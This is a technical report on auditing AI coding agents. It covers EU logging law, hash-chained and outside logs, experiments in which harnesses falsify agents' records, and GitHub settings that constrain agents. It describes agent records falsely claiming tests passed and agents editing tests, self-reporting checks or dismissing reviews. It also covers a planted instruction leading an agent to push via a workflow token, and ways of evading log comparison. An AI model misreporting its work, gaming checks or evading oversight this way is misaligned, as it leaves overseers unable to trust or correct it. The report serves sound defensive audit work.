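Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must design the system to do this. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that the system generates, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under each party's control, so a deployer need not keep logs that only its supplier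 holds.

None of the three articles requires a hash chain or an append-only log. Article 12 prescribes specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images.

These duties do not apply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Sharif's draft still gives. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by purpose, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Sharif's draft also cites Article 12 for the six-month minimum, which is in Articles 19 and 26(6).

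The billing agent would normally fall outside all of this, because correcting invoices is not a high-risk use, but the company still has to choose a retention period. Sharif recommends twelve months for high-risk systems and six for others. Six months could easily be too short. The complaint in the bank scenario arrives months after the assistant's introduction, and an instruction planted in an agent's saved memory may do nothing until long after the session that saved it. It also makes sense to keep the different logs for the same length of time, because an auditor who has the harness's January entries but not GitHub's has much less to check them against.

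### Privacy, secrets and hashes

A complete log of an agent's work includes a copy of everything the agent read. If the agent fetches a customer's invoices to reproduce a rounding error, the invoices go into the log. If it prints its machine's settings, passwords may go in too. An append-only log makes this worse because it is designed to stop people from removing entries.

To deal with this, Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs and records their SHA-256 hashes instead. A company that wants the content has to store it in a separate system with its own access controls. Another IETF draft, on verifiable agent conversations, has a format for recording the messages, tool calls and reasoning.

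A log that stores only hashes can leave an auditor unable to recover what the agent read. If the outsider who planted the hidden instruction for agents in the bug report later deletes it, the report will no longer match the hash. The auditor will know that the agent read a different version, but not what that version contained. Sharif's format also hashes the arguments of tool calls, so an auditor could distinguish an ordinary push from a force push only by guessing the command and hashing the guess.

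Outsiders can also guess the text behind a hash, so hashes do not fully protect privacy. A nine-digit customer number has only a billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them within minutes. In the first version of Sharif's draft, a sample log of a £500 payment includes a hash of the agent's input that begins 9f86d081884c7d659a, as does the SHA-256 hash of the word "test". That was presumably a placeholder, but a real input that short would be just as easy to identify. A company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, as long as it stores that value with the content and not in the log.

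European data protection law often entitles people to have their data erased. In Sharif's format, the operator then replaces the log entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the original's time and identifier and gives the reason for the deletion. After the replacement, the next entry's hash no longer matches, so the tombstone also keeps the original entry's hash, and the checking program accepts the break.

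A dishonest operator who wanted to hide the failed test at 10:09 could replace that entry with a tombstone and cite a privacy request. The auditor would see that an entry had existed but would have to rely on the operator to say what kind it was. Requiring a second person to approve each deletion would help. If each entry has its own encryption key, as in Agent Flight Recorder, a company can instead make an entry unreadable by destroying its key, which leaves the chain intact.

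Agent logs contain information about employees as well as customers. In the billing example, the log shows when Engineer B commented and how long the approval took. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using such logs as an excuse to watch workers, and suggest recording who reads the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that even a public log containing only hashes shows that an interaction took place and when.

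For a coding agent, a reasonable compromise is to keep commands, results and commit hashes readable, since they are seldom private, and to put longer texts in encrypted storage, with only their hashes in the log. The harness should remove passwords and keys before it writes anything. It can still record the name of the credential the agent used.

### When the log is missing

An auditor sometimes has no log, because nobody wrote one, somebody deleted it, or a supplier will not hand it over. In a third experiment, Nian and colleagues tested whether an auditor could still work out which agent had written which part of a text. Their method slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. A program with the keys can then scan the finished text and estimate where one agent stopped and another started.

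With four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test that removed everything identifying the agents, it scored between 21.5% and 24.5%, while other methods scored at most 4.2%. The other methods' low scores suggest that this test used a stricter measure than ordinary accuracy, on which random guessing among four to six agents would score about as well as the method did. Even on a stricter measure, the method's score is far too low to rely on.

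The method can show who probably wrote a passage and roughly in what order the agents worked, but not the arguments of a tool call or whether anyone approved the call. It works only if the company set up the keys before the agents ran.

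## Whether the log is true

The test failed at 10:09. If the harness recorded the failure and somebody changed the entry a week later, an anchored hash chain exposes the change. But if the harness itself wrote "all tests passed" at 10:09, because of a bug or because somebody had programmed it to, every hash is correct from the start, and the auditor's program accepts a false log.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

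A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it. It is complete if every relevant action has an entry, and true if events happened as the entries describe. Hashes and signatures protect a log's integrity but don't ensure that it is complete or true.

Designers of agent logs tend to acknowledge this. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of Agent Flight Recorder. The seal in *NovaFabric* covers what its software observed at the edge of the system, and an auditor still has to trust that software.

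*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives an invented example of a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have been using the same account. Checking the signatures again won't show which of these happened.

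The paper also proves that no cleverer way of reading the log would help. Suppose the firm claims that a person approved every email the agent sent in a month. In one version of that month, the agent sent three approved emails. In another, it also sent an unapproved fourth and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both versions, so any rule for reading it must give the same answer in both. Either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them, so the only safe answer is that the log is not enough to tell. A record that would have captured the fourth email, and that the agent's side does not write, removes the problem.

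Numbering the entries helps a little. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for investigating groups of agents in which independent recorders number everything that passes through each channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers. If the harness did the numbering, it could leave out an entry and give its number to the next one, so there would be no gap. Even independent recorders miss anything an agent does through a channel they don't monitor.

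### Records with only one writer

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. They found none. Only three frameworks had an append-only log, and in each case the framework itself wrote it. One of the three also computed a checksum over its log.

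A language model searched the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company repeated the work and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, giving the last one partial credit. Two people checked some of the audit's verdicts on other questions and agreed with 26 of 33, just short of the researchers' 80% threshold. On this question, people re-judged only the disputed verdict, and they agreed with the first model. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

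The researchers then tested whether a hash chain detects falsehoods written by the harness. They added one to aider, an open-source coding tool, and modified the tool to falsify its record during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never produced, claiming that the agent had re-run all the tests and they had passed. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

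SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, can produce a misleading record even when nobody has sabotaged it. It accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the prompt. It does the same with some calls whose arguments it doesn't accept. In 28 unmodified runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, and 19 of the 28 records lacked at least one call.

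SWE-agent had refused most of these calls, so the gaps mainly concern what the model tried to do. An auditor could still care a great deal about those attempts, for example if an agent asked in one reply to read a file, run the tests and delete the customer table.

Most records were better than this. The researchers checked 365 records they had not altered and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. Their checks failed to catch four more SWE-agent records with calls missing. But an auditor looking at one of these faulty records would see nothing wrong with it.

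### What careful readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor can spot a false record by reading it closely. They used fourteen programming tasks, eight based on faults from real products and six from a public collection of bug reports. Five harnesses attempted each task twice with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which gave 140 runs. Three models then examined the records, along with the output of the failing test from before the run and the final diff, neither of which the harness had written.

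Each examiner had to name the fault the agent was working on and quote its evidence. A program classed a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words. This rule is generous because it counts test results saved by the harness. The examiners also labelled their own evidence, without knowing how the program would label it.

For the last part of the test, the researchers copied 115 records and changed one thing in each copy. They removed an item, rewrote one (turning a failed test into a passed one, for example) or added something that had never happened. Readers saw one copy at a time and had to decide whether anyone had altered it.

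| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence corroborated, by the program's count | Evidence corroborated, by the reader's own count | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

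The records helped the models find the fault. With only the final code, the models named it in 17% of runs or fewer. Part of the improvement came from the test output and the diff, since Claude named the fault in 64% of runs from those two alone.

All three models overrated their evidence, by between 18 and 55 percentage points. The researchers predicted that Claude would again overrate its evidence by at least 10 points on the runs with GPT-5.5, and the gap was 30 points. A company that uses a model to summarise a log therefore shouldn't rely on the model's own account of how well the evidence supports the summary.

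The last two columns of the table have to be read together, because Gemini flagged 85% of the altered copies but also two in five of the originals. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how far a detection rate alone can mislead. Mohammadi inserted faults into an agent's runs and gave a model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault, the reply was the same as in the fault-free run, so the model could not have detected the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, because it flagged the same share of the fault-free runs.

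When few logs are false, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 logs are false. At Claude's rates, an auditor would get about 5 correct warnings and about 52 false ones, and would miss the other 5 false logs.

Twenty people judged the altered and original copies, three to each copy, and the table gives their majority verdicts. They were volunteers the researchers knew, not professional auditors, who might do better. The forgeries were also harder to catch than a careless forger's would be. The researchers fixed their forging program five times, until Claude could pick the altered copy from a pair only 57.5% of the time.

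Missing material was the hardest to notice. When asked outright whether the aider records were faithful, Claude objected to 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also to 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek objected to 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 honest ones. It objected to 11 of the 14 records with the invented paragraph, the same number as for the honest ones. Claude objected to all 14 records with the invented paragraph, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

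### A second account, and how to compare it

Mohammadi found that when he told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of those four types and raised no false alarms in 100 fault-free runs. Reading an accurate log more carefully can therefore reveal an agent's mistakes, but if the log is false, the reader needs something else to compare it with.

Dai and colleagues get this from an outside log, which a separate process writes beyond the harness's control. Whatever a harness does, it has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they record at both of those boundaries:

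1. A proxy between the harness and the model records every request and every reply.
2. A monitor on the machine records every program that starts, its exit code (a number that is zero if the program reports success) and every file that changes.
3. Both write to an append-only, hash-chained database, and a public service timestamps its latest hash.
4. After the run, a program divides the harness's record into units: a piece of the agent's text, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output.
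5. The program looks for each unit of the model traffic in the harness's record. If one is missing, the harness left it out.
6. It then looks for each unit of the harness's record in the outside log. If one is missing there, the harness invented or rewrote it.

In the billing example, the proxy would have recorded the harness sending "one test failed" to the model at 10:09. Step 5 would flag that output as missing from the harness's record, and step 6 would flag "all tests passed" as an entry in the record that never went through the proxy.

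Both directions are necessary because a harness could add any number of flattering sentences under step 5 alone and leave out anything embarrassing under step 6 alone. Financial auditors similarly trace entries in both directions between the books and outside documents.

A program makes the comparison because the outside log did little to help the model examiners. On the original runs, it changed the rate at which they named the fault by two points or less. The researchers didn't test whether it helped the examiners spot alterations.

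The comparison needs a short list of exemptions, since harnesses legitimately write some text of their own. These exemptions affect how far to trust the results:

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged in step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with DeepSeek, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
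| Runs with GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figure of 1 in 115 is not a fair measurement, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. Most of the 37 alarms came from the final tool output of a run, which the harness saves but never sends to the model.

The test on 84 records is much stronger evidence, because the researchers had committed every rule and exemption before the runs began. Step 5 reported missing calls in 15 of these records, all from SWE-agent, and those calls really were missing. The test therefore produced no false alarms, though zero in 84 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. To check that the rules weren't too lax to flag anything, the researchers also compared 199 clean records with the outside log of a different run, and the program flagged every one.

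The 52 in the last row also depends on a correction. The scoring script the researchers had prepared could not read opencode's database properly and found only 3 of opencode's 8 omissions. They later fixed this and counted all 8; without the fix, the total would be 47.

In another test, DeepSeek acted as an attacker. It received the comparison rules, the exemptions and the contents of the outside log, and tried to add one undetected falsehood to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new wording failed. The other 35 copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the same record, and all of them succeeded, because the program checked only whether the sentence had ever passed through the proxy. In the billing example, a harness could copy a real "all tests passed" from 11:12 into the entry for 10:09. A stricter rule allows each sentence in the outside log to support only one entry. In the second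 round, the attacker knew about this rule, and it still caught all 50 attempts. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline, another coding tool.

The outside log adds little overhead. The proxy typically added about a millisecond to a model call, and the log took up less than three times the space of the records it checked.

Companies can also capture the data with existing techniques. *AgentSight* (2025) watches both an agent's traffic with the model and its actions on the machine. It does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system. *AgentLoupe* (2026) works similarly and also tags related events with a shared number, so that an auditor can tell which actions followed from which conversation. Neither requires changes to the agent's code.

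Whether a log is true depends more on where its data is captured than on where the log is kept. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) puts the log store and the signing key beyond the reach of the agent's tools, which protects the log from the agent. But its collector may take its data from events the harness emits or from the harness's transcript. If the harness leaves something out, the collector will sign an incomplete log.

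### What the outside log can miss

A dishonest harness could send the model the same false information that it writes in its record. That information then passes through the proxy, so the proxy's record matches the harness's. Dai and colleagues built such a harness, which changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. A test failed in 11 of 14 runs, giving the harness a result to falsify. The monitor on the machine had recorded the test program's real exit codes, and checking them revealed the falsification in all 11 runs, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

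The extra evidence made one reader, Claude, less accurate about the two of the 14 runs in which the agent never fixed the fault. Claude correctly reported both as unfixed when it had only the harness's record, but reported both as fixed when it also had the outside log, which included the false test results in the model traffic. Two runs are too few to give a rate, but a reader can easily mistake proof that somebody sent a statement for proof that the statement is true.

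An exit code gives very little information. Suppose the agent's last command prints an invoice total of $3.99 and the harness records $4.00. The command succeeded, so its exit code is zero, and because its output was the last of the run, the harness never sent it to the model. Nothing in the outside log contradicts the false total. One of the two alterations that the comparison missed in the 84-run test was also in a final output, but it changed "failed" to "passed", which an exit code could have exposed.

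Step 6 also skips the instructions in the record, because this design has no independent record of them. A harness could misreport what Engineer A asked for, and the comparison would not detect it. The auditor would need the original request from another source, such as the company's ticket system.

All of this assumes the harness can't write to the outside log or reach the model by another route. In the 84 runs, the researchers enforced this by putting the harness on a closed network whose only exit was the proxy, and no other connection succeeded. They had no such defence against the operator, who owns the database and can remove its protections, then rewrite both accounts so that they agree.

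The company that provides the model may hold a third record. The researchers retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. Every copy matched the outside log byte for byte, so the comparison gave the same results with either set. An operator can't alter the provider's copies, which makes them a good check on the operator, but they cover only calls to the model, not what happened on the machine.

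The provider's copies may also be incomplete. For the two harnesses that the researchers tested later, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. The researchers had collected the original 708 within 24 hours, so an auditor who arrives months later may not find them. If the provider also runs the harness as a service, its copies are not independent of the operator.

The study had one operator, five harnesses and fourteen tasks, and no run lasted more than seven minutes. Agents in real use can run for hours, and harnesses often shorten or summarise old material to make room for new. In 6 of 28 clean cline records, step 5 already flagged long files that cline had saved in shortened form. These differences were real but innocent, and longer runs would probably produce more of them for an auditor to sort through.

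## How pull-request permissions limit what an agent can change

Permissions can block a bad merge before it happens, while even a complete and accurate log shows it only afterward. When an agent tries to push code or merge a pull request, GitHub checks the agent's credential and the repository's rules, and can refuse. Many of the most useful rules are off until an administrator turns them on.

### Instructions and refusals

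Companies usually give coding agents standing instructions in a repository file, such as AGENTS.md. GitHub suggests that large customers include a line telling agents to get explicit approval before changing workflow files, which define the repository's automated jobs. But it also warns that not every agent reads every kind of instruction file, so an agent may never see that line.

The server can refuse the same change. A company can withhold the separate permission that an agent's token needs to push changes to workflow files. In private repositories on some paid plans, an administrator can also add a push rule. GitHub's *About rulesets* explains that such a rule blocks any push that changes the named files or folders, on every branch and in every fork (a linked copy of the repository). The push fails regardless of what the agent has read.

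Instructions are useful for things no permission can express, such as "add the charges before rounding", but they shouldn't count as limits. The instruction files need protection too, because one edit can change how agents behave in many later sessions. GitHub recommends rules that require a person to review any change to these files.

### From reading to deployment

A token can grant far more access than a task needs. When GitHub (2022) introduced "fine-grained" tokens, it explained that its older "classic" tokens could reach every repository their owner could reach, and could last forever. A company can limit a fine-grained token to chosen repositories and give it an expiry date. It can also choose from more than 50 separate permissions, most of which an agent fixing invoices will never need.

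Here is the path that a change takes, with the permissions an agent would need to perform each step itself.

| Step | Permission | What GitHub can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Contents: read | Access to repositories outside the token's list |
| Create a branch | Contents: write | Branch names that match a restricted pattern |
| Push commits | Contents: write, plus Workflows: write for workflow files | Pushes to a protected branch, force pushes, changes to named files |
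| Open a pull request | Pull requests: write | A request from a token without this permission |
| Run checks | None, if a push starts them | A result from an unexpected source |
| Review | Pull requests: write | Dismissal of another reviewer's objection, if a rule restricts it |
| Approve | Pull requests: write | An author's approval of their own pull request |
| Merge | Contents: write | A merge without the required approvals and checks |
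| Deploy | Depends on the company's deployment system | A deployment from a branch other than main |

GitHub's permissions are broader than the individual steps of a pull request. A token that can push a branch can also merge, and one that can open a pull request can also approve one. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* lists a single permission for submitting a review, whether it is a comment, a request for changes or an approval. Likewise, one organisation-wide setting controls whether GitHub's automated workflows can "create and approve pull requests".

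A company therefore can't use the token alone to let an agent propose changes but not approve them. GitHub stops authors from approving their own pull requests, so the ability to approve matters mainly for pull requests that somebody else opened. The company has to restrict that ability through rules on the main branch, or not give the agent the token.

Deployment often starts automatically after a merge, so the merge is the last point where anyone can stop the change. GitHub can store deployment credentials so that only jobs running from main receive them. If the agent holds those credentials, it can deploy without a pull request.

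### Rules for the main branch

GitHub has older branch protection rules and newer rulesets. Both can apply to the same branch, and when they differ, the strictest version of each rule applies. If one requires two approvals and the other three, a pull request needs three. Anyone who can read a repository can see its active rulesets, so an auditor can check them without administrator access.

Requiring pull requests stops an agent from pushing a fix straight to main. By itself, the rule does little more. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* says that the pull request has to exist but doesn't necessarily need approval, so an agent could open one and merge it immediately.

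An administrator can require a set number of accounts with write permission to approve a pull request before it is merged, which prevents an author from merging alone. A reviewer can also request changes, which blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. However, anyone with write permission, normally including the agent, can dismiss that review. A repository with agents should therefore use the setting that restricts who can dismiss reviews.

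GitHub can also require that all comments be resolved. An agent may be able to mark a comment as resolved, so meeting this requirement doesn't prove that the reviewer was satisfied.

**Code owners.** A file named CODEOWNERS lists the people or teams responsible for particular files, and an administrator can require approval from one of them. With only the approval rule, somebody who has never seen the billing code could approve a change to it. If a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. GitHub reads the list from the branch that will receive the change, so an agent can't make itself an owner and benefit from that in the same pull request. If the list contains only people, at least one approval must come from a person's account.

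GitHub normally keeps an approval valid when the author adds new commits. In the billing example, the agent could have pushed another version a few seconds after Engineer B approved version 91d0 at 11:40, and the approval would still have counted. When **dismissal of stale approvals** is on, GitHub saves the diff that the reviewer approved and cancels the approval if the diff changes.

**Approval of the latest push by someone else.** This rule requires approval from someone other than the last account to push. Without it, an engineer could add a commit to the agent's branch and then approve the pull request, which GitHub doesn't treat as self-approval because the agent is the author. The rule doesn't cancel older approvals, and GitHub advises companies worried about "hijacked" pull requests, where someone adds unapproved content after approval, to dismiss stale reviews as well.

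Required checks keep out changes that fail the tests, but they have gaps. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, anyone with write permission can set the result of any check, so an agent with a suitable token could report that its own tests had passed. An administrator can prevent this by accepting results from only one named app. GitHub also accepts a skipped check, so a workflow that skips the tests under some condition can let an untested change through. An agent may also edit a test until its code passes. The edit will appear in the diff, but a person has to notice it.

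**Bans on force pushes and deletion.** A force push can replace main with commits that nobody approved and hide old ones. GitHub blocks force pushes to a protected branch and its deletion unless an administrator allows them.

By default, the older branch protection rules don't apply to administrators, though a setting can change that. In a ruleset, an administrator lists who may bypass it, but administrators who aren't on the list can still edit the ruleset. An agent with administrator powers, like those at Bashi AI, could therefore remove every rule described here.

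**Merge queues.** Two changes can each pass the tests and still fail together. One agent might rename the function that rounds totals while another adds a new call to it under the old name. A company can require every branch to be up to date with main before it merges, but then every other open pull request has to be updated and tested again after each merge. A merge queue automates this. It tests each change on top of the latest main and any changes ahead of it in the queue, and merges it only if the tests pass. This saves a lot of waiting when agents open many pull requests a day. The queue doesn't add a human review of the combined code.

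GitLab, a competing platform, has close equivalents. It calls a pull request a "merge request" and a merge queue a "merge train". Paid plans can require approvals, cancel them after new commits, and refuse approvals from the author or from anyone who added a commit. GitLab has separate lists of who can push to a protected branch and who can merge into it, so an agent can be allowed to propose a change but not to merge it.

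### Copilot cloud agent

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has several of these limits built in. According to GitHub, only people with write access to the repository can assign it work, and it never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes hidden text, such as comments that don't appear on the page, before passing a request to the agent.

Copilot can push to only one branch, normally a new one whose name begins with "copilot/". If somebody mentions Copilot on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch instead. It can't run Git's push command directly and can use only a simple push operation that GitHub provides. It can start work without a pull request, as GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes, so a branch may hold several rounds of changes before anyone formally reviews them.

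Copilot opens pull requests as drafts. A person has to mark each one as ready, and Copilot can neither approve nor merge it. Approval from the person who requested the work doesn't count, so an engineer can't get code into main alone by having Copilot write it and then approving it as if it were a colleague's.

This protection depends on the repository requiring approvals. If it requires none, Engineer A can ask for a change, mark the draft as ready and merge it without reading it. GitHub lists human review before merging among Copilot's protections, but in such a repository GitHub only requires that a person perform the merge. GitHub tells large customers that the built-in protections "are not sufficient on their own" and recommends adding code owners and independent review.

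Companies can also run Copilot on a schedule or in response to events. GitHub then attributes the work to the person who set up the automation, who can't approve it. By default, events from people without write access don't start an automation.

Running the tests can be dangerous because they execute the agent's new code. For example, if the tests run in a workflow whose token can write to the repository, a planted instruction could lead Copilot to add code to a test file that uses the token to push a commit. The workflow would run that code before anyone had reviewed it, and could push outside Copilot's branch even though Copilot itself can't.

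By default, GitHub holds Copilot's workflow runs until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares this to the treatment of an outside contributor to an open-source project, and notes that the approval step delays test results for Copilot's work. Administrators have been able to turn off the approval requirement since March 2026, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

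A company that wants the faster setting can reduce the risk by giving the test workflow a read-only token and no secrets, because the tests for a rounding function need neither write access nor secrets.

### Safe outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs Copilot and other companies' agents inside GitHub's automated workflows, keeps the credential for making changes away from the agent. The agent can only ask for a change, and a separate job decides whether to carry it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes the process, which for the billing fix would work like this:

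1. The agent edits its own copy of the repository and commits the fix there.
2. It writes a structured request to open a pull request, with a title and description. Its commits go into a patch, a file that lists the changes line by line.
3. A separate job, which has write permission, checks the request against limits that the company set beforehand.
4. If the request passes, the job applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens the pull request.

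If somebody has changed the same lines on main in the meantime, the job bases the branch on the older version and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve.

By default, the job opens at most one pull request per run, with at most 100 files and a patch of up to 1,024 kilobytes. It opens the pull request as a draft unless the company has chosen otherwise, and the agent can't override that choice. The company sets the target branch, and the agent can pick another only from a list the company has approved.

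The job rejects patches that touch certain files, including the project's dependency lists, the agent's instruction files, CODEOWNERS, and anything in a top-level folder whose name begins with a dot, such as the one that holds workflows. A company can have the job open an issue instead, so that a person can decide. It can also limit the agent to a list of named files, and a change must then touch only files that are on that list and not protected. For an agent that only fixes invoices, a short list of billing files would be sensible.

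Safe outputs also separate powers that GitHub's tokens combine. Opening a pull request and submitting a review are different types of request, and a company can enable one without the other. If it enables reviews, it can restrict them to comments, which GitHub recommends as the default. The job's token may still be able to approve pull requests, so the separation depends on the job's code being correct and on the agent never obtaining the token.

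These limits don't show whether the code is good. A small patch that adds a hidden discount to one allowed billing file would pass all of them, so a reviewer or a test still has to catch it. By default, pull requests from these workflows don't start the tests, so a company that relies on required checks has to set up a way to trigger them.

### The two-person rule in SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for protecting software against tampering. The highest of the four levels in its source specification requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch before it is merged. Either one uploads the change and the other reviews it, or both review it. They must agree to the final version, so an approval doesn't cover commits that the author adds later.

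A trusted person is a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. An agent does not count as one, however reliable it is. If the agent uploads the billing fix from its own account and Engineer B approves it, Engineer B is only one of the two trusted people required.

Taken literally, the SLSA rule requires two people to review an agent's pull request, while one reviewer is enough for a pull request that a person wrote. Asking for the fix doesn't make Engineer A one of the two, because Engineer A agreed to a task and may never have read the code that came back. GitHub's rule about Copilot's requesters comes close to counting the requester, however. The extra review takes engineers' time, which is a real drawback for a company that adopted agents to save it.

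### A repository with one agent and three engineers

The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* makes several GitHub settings mandatory. These include requiring a pull request with at least one approval, dismissing stale approvals, and blocking force pushes and branch deletion. Someone other than the person who made the latest push must approve it, and checks must pass on an up-to-date branch. Nobody may bypass the required pull request. Review by code owners is optional.

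Those settings work well when every account belongs to a different person, but an agent with its own account lets one engineer request a change, approve it and merge it. GitHub accepts the engineer as an independent reviewer because the agent is both the author and the last to push. The special rule about requesters covers only Copilot.

The following configuration closes that gap. Engineers A and B have write access, and Engineer C is the administrator. The agent is the company's own, not Copilot.

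| Subject | Setting |
|---|---|
| Agent's account | Its own, with write access to this repository only |
| Agent's token | Read and write for Contents and Pull requests, no other write permissions, expires after 30 days |
| Approvals on main | Two, including one from a code owner; new commits cancel them; someone other than the last to push must approve |
| Code owners | Engineers A, B and C, for every file |
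| Checks on main | Tests must pass on an up-to-date branch, with GitHub's own workflow app as the only accepted source |
| Pushes to main | Only the three engineers may merge; no force pushes or deletion |
| Bypass list for main | Empty |
| Dismissing reviews | Only Engineer C |
| Other branches | The agent can create and change only branches whose names begin with "agent/" |
| Test workflow | Read-only token, no secrets |

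With these settings, GitHub would refuse each of the following.

| Attempted action | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|
| Agent pushes a commit straight to main | Main requires a pull request |
| Agent pushes to Engineer B's branch | The name doesn't begin with "agent/" |
| Agent changes the test workflow on its own branch | Its token lacks the Workflows permission |
| Agent reports that the tests have passed | Its token lacks the permission, and the rule accepts results only from the workflow app |
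| Agent approves its own pull request | Authors can't approve their own work |
| Agent dismisses Engineer B's request for changes | Only Engineer C can dismiss reviews |
| Engineer A approves the agent's pull request and tries to merge it alone | It needs a second approval |
| Engineer B tries to merge after the agent has added a commit to an approved pull request | The new commit cancelled the approvals |
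| Agent merges its pull request after two approvals | Only the engineers can merge |
| Engineer A merges their own pull request with only the agent's approval | It needs a second approval and a code owner's |
| Engineer C merges without any approvals | Nobody can bypass the rules on main |

The agent can still read the code, create a branch, push a fix, open a pull request and answer comments.

Every ordinary merge requires at least two engineers. If the agent opens the pull request, two engineers have to approve it. If an engineer opens it, at least one of the other two engineers has to approve it, and the agent can give the second approval.

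The one exception is when Engineer A opens a pull request from the agent's branch, because the agent is then no longer the author and can approve it. If the agent then pushes a new version, its own approval and Engineer B's would meet the approval requirement, even if Engineer A never read that version. GitHub can also require a set number of approvals from a named team. Requiring two from a team of only the engineers would close this gap, but Engineer A's own pull requests would then need approval from both colleagues. With three engineers, one person's holiday could stop the other two from merging their own pull requests. It may be easier to require that the agent always open its own pull requests.

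None of these settings stops Engineer C from turning off a rule, merging a change and turning the rule back on. GitHub's audit log records changes to rulesets, so someone other than Engineer C should be reading it. GitHub recommends sending the log to a separate monitoring system.

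## When agents approve and merge through people's accounts

The three-engineer configuration works only if GitHub can distinguish the agent from the engineers, but it can only distinguish between accounts. If an agent works through Engineer B's account, it can approve Engineer A's pull request, and GitHub will count the approval as Engineer B's.

At Bashi AI, agents routinely approved and merged pull requests through people's accounts. Manji, the startup's technical lead, studied all 786 pull requests that the team merged in its product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026. The company's software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected those documents, so it was preparing for an outside audit and had to explain how each change reached the product.

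### One account, many sessions

The team consisted of Manji and two software engineers, all of whom used agents. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, at the same time. One session kept track of the work, wrote instructions for the others and ran the merges. Another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. The rest mostly wrote code. The sessions had no GitHub accounts of their own and mainly used Manji's, which had permission to open, approve and merge pull requests and to change the branch rules.

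Manji associates 657 of the 786 pull requests with agents. Of these, 229 have an explicit marker, such as a line in a commit naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 have no marker, but they came from Manji's account, and his agent sessions opened nearly everything that account opened. He could check this for the 342 that the team merged after the surviving transcripts begin, and a session had opened 330 of them. Of the remaining pull requests, 63 came from a bot that updates outside software libraries and 66 came from the engineers' accounts without a marker. Agents may have worked on some of those 66 too, because the engineers didn't consistently mark agents' work.

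### Testing the gate from the records

The rules for main required approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of one required check. Manji didn't assume that GitHub had always enforced them. He recomputed the result for each merged pull request from GitHub's own records, as follows:

1. Find the last commit in the pull request before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that commit, submitted before the merge by an account other than the author's. Ignore it if somebody dismissed it or the same reviewer later gave another verdict.
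3. Find the latest run of the required check on that commit that started before the merge. It must have finished before the merge, and passed.
4. Count the merge as properly gated only if it meets both conditions.

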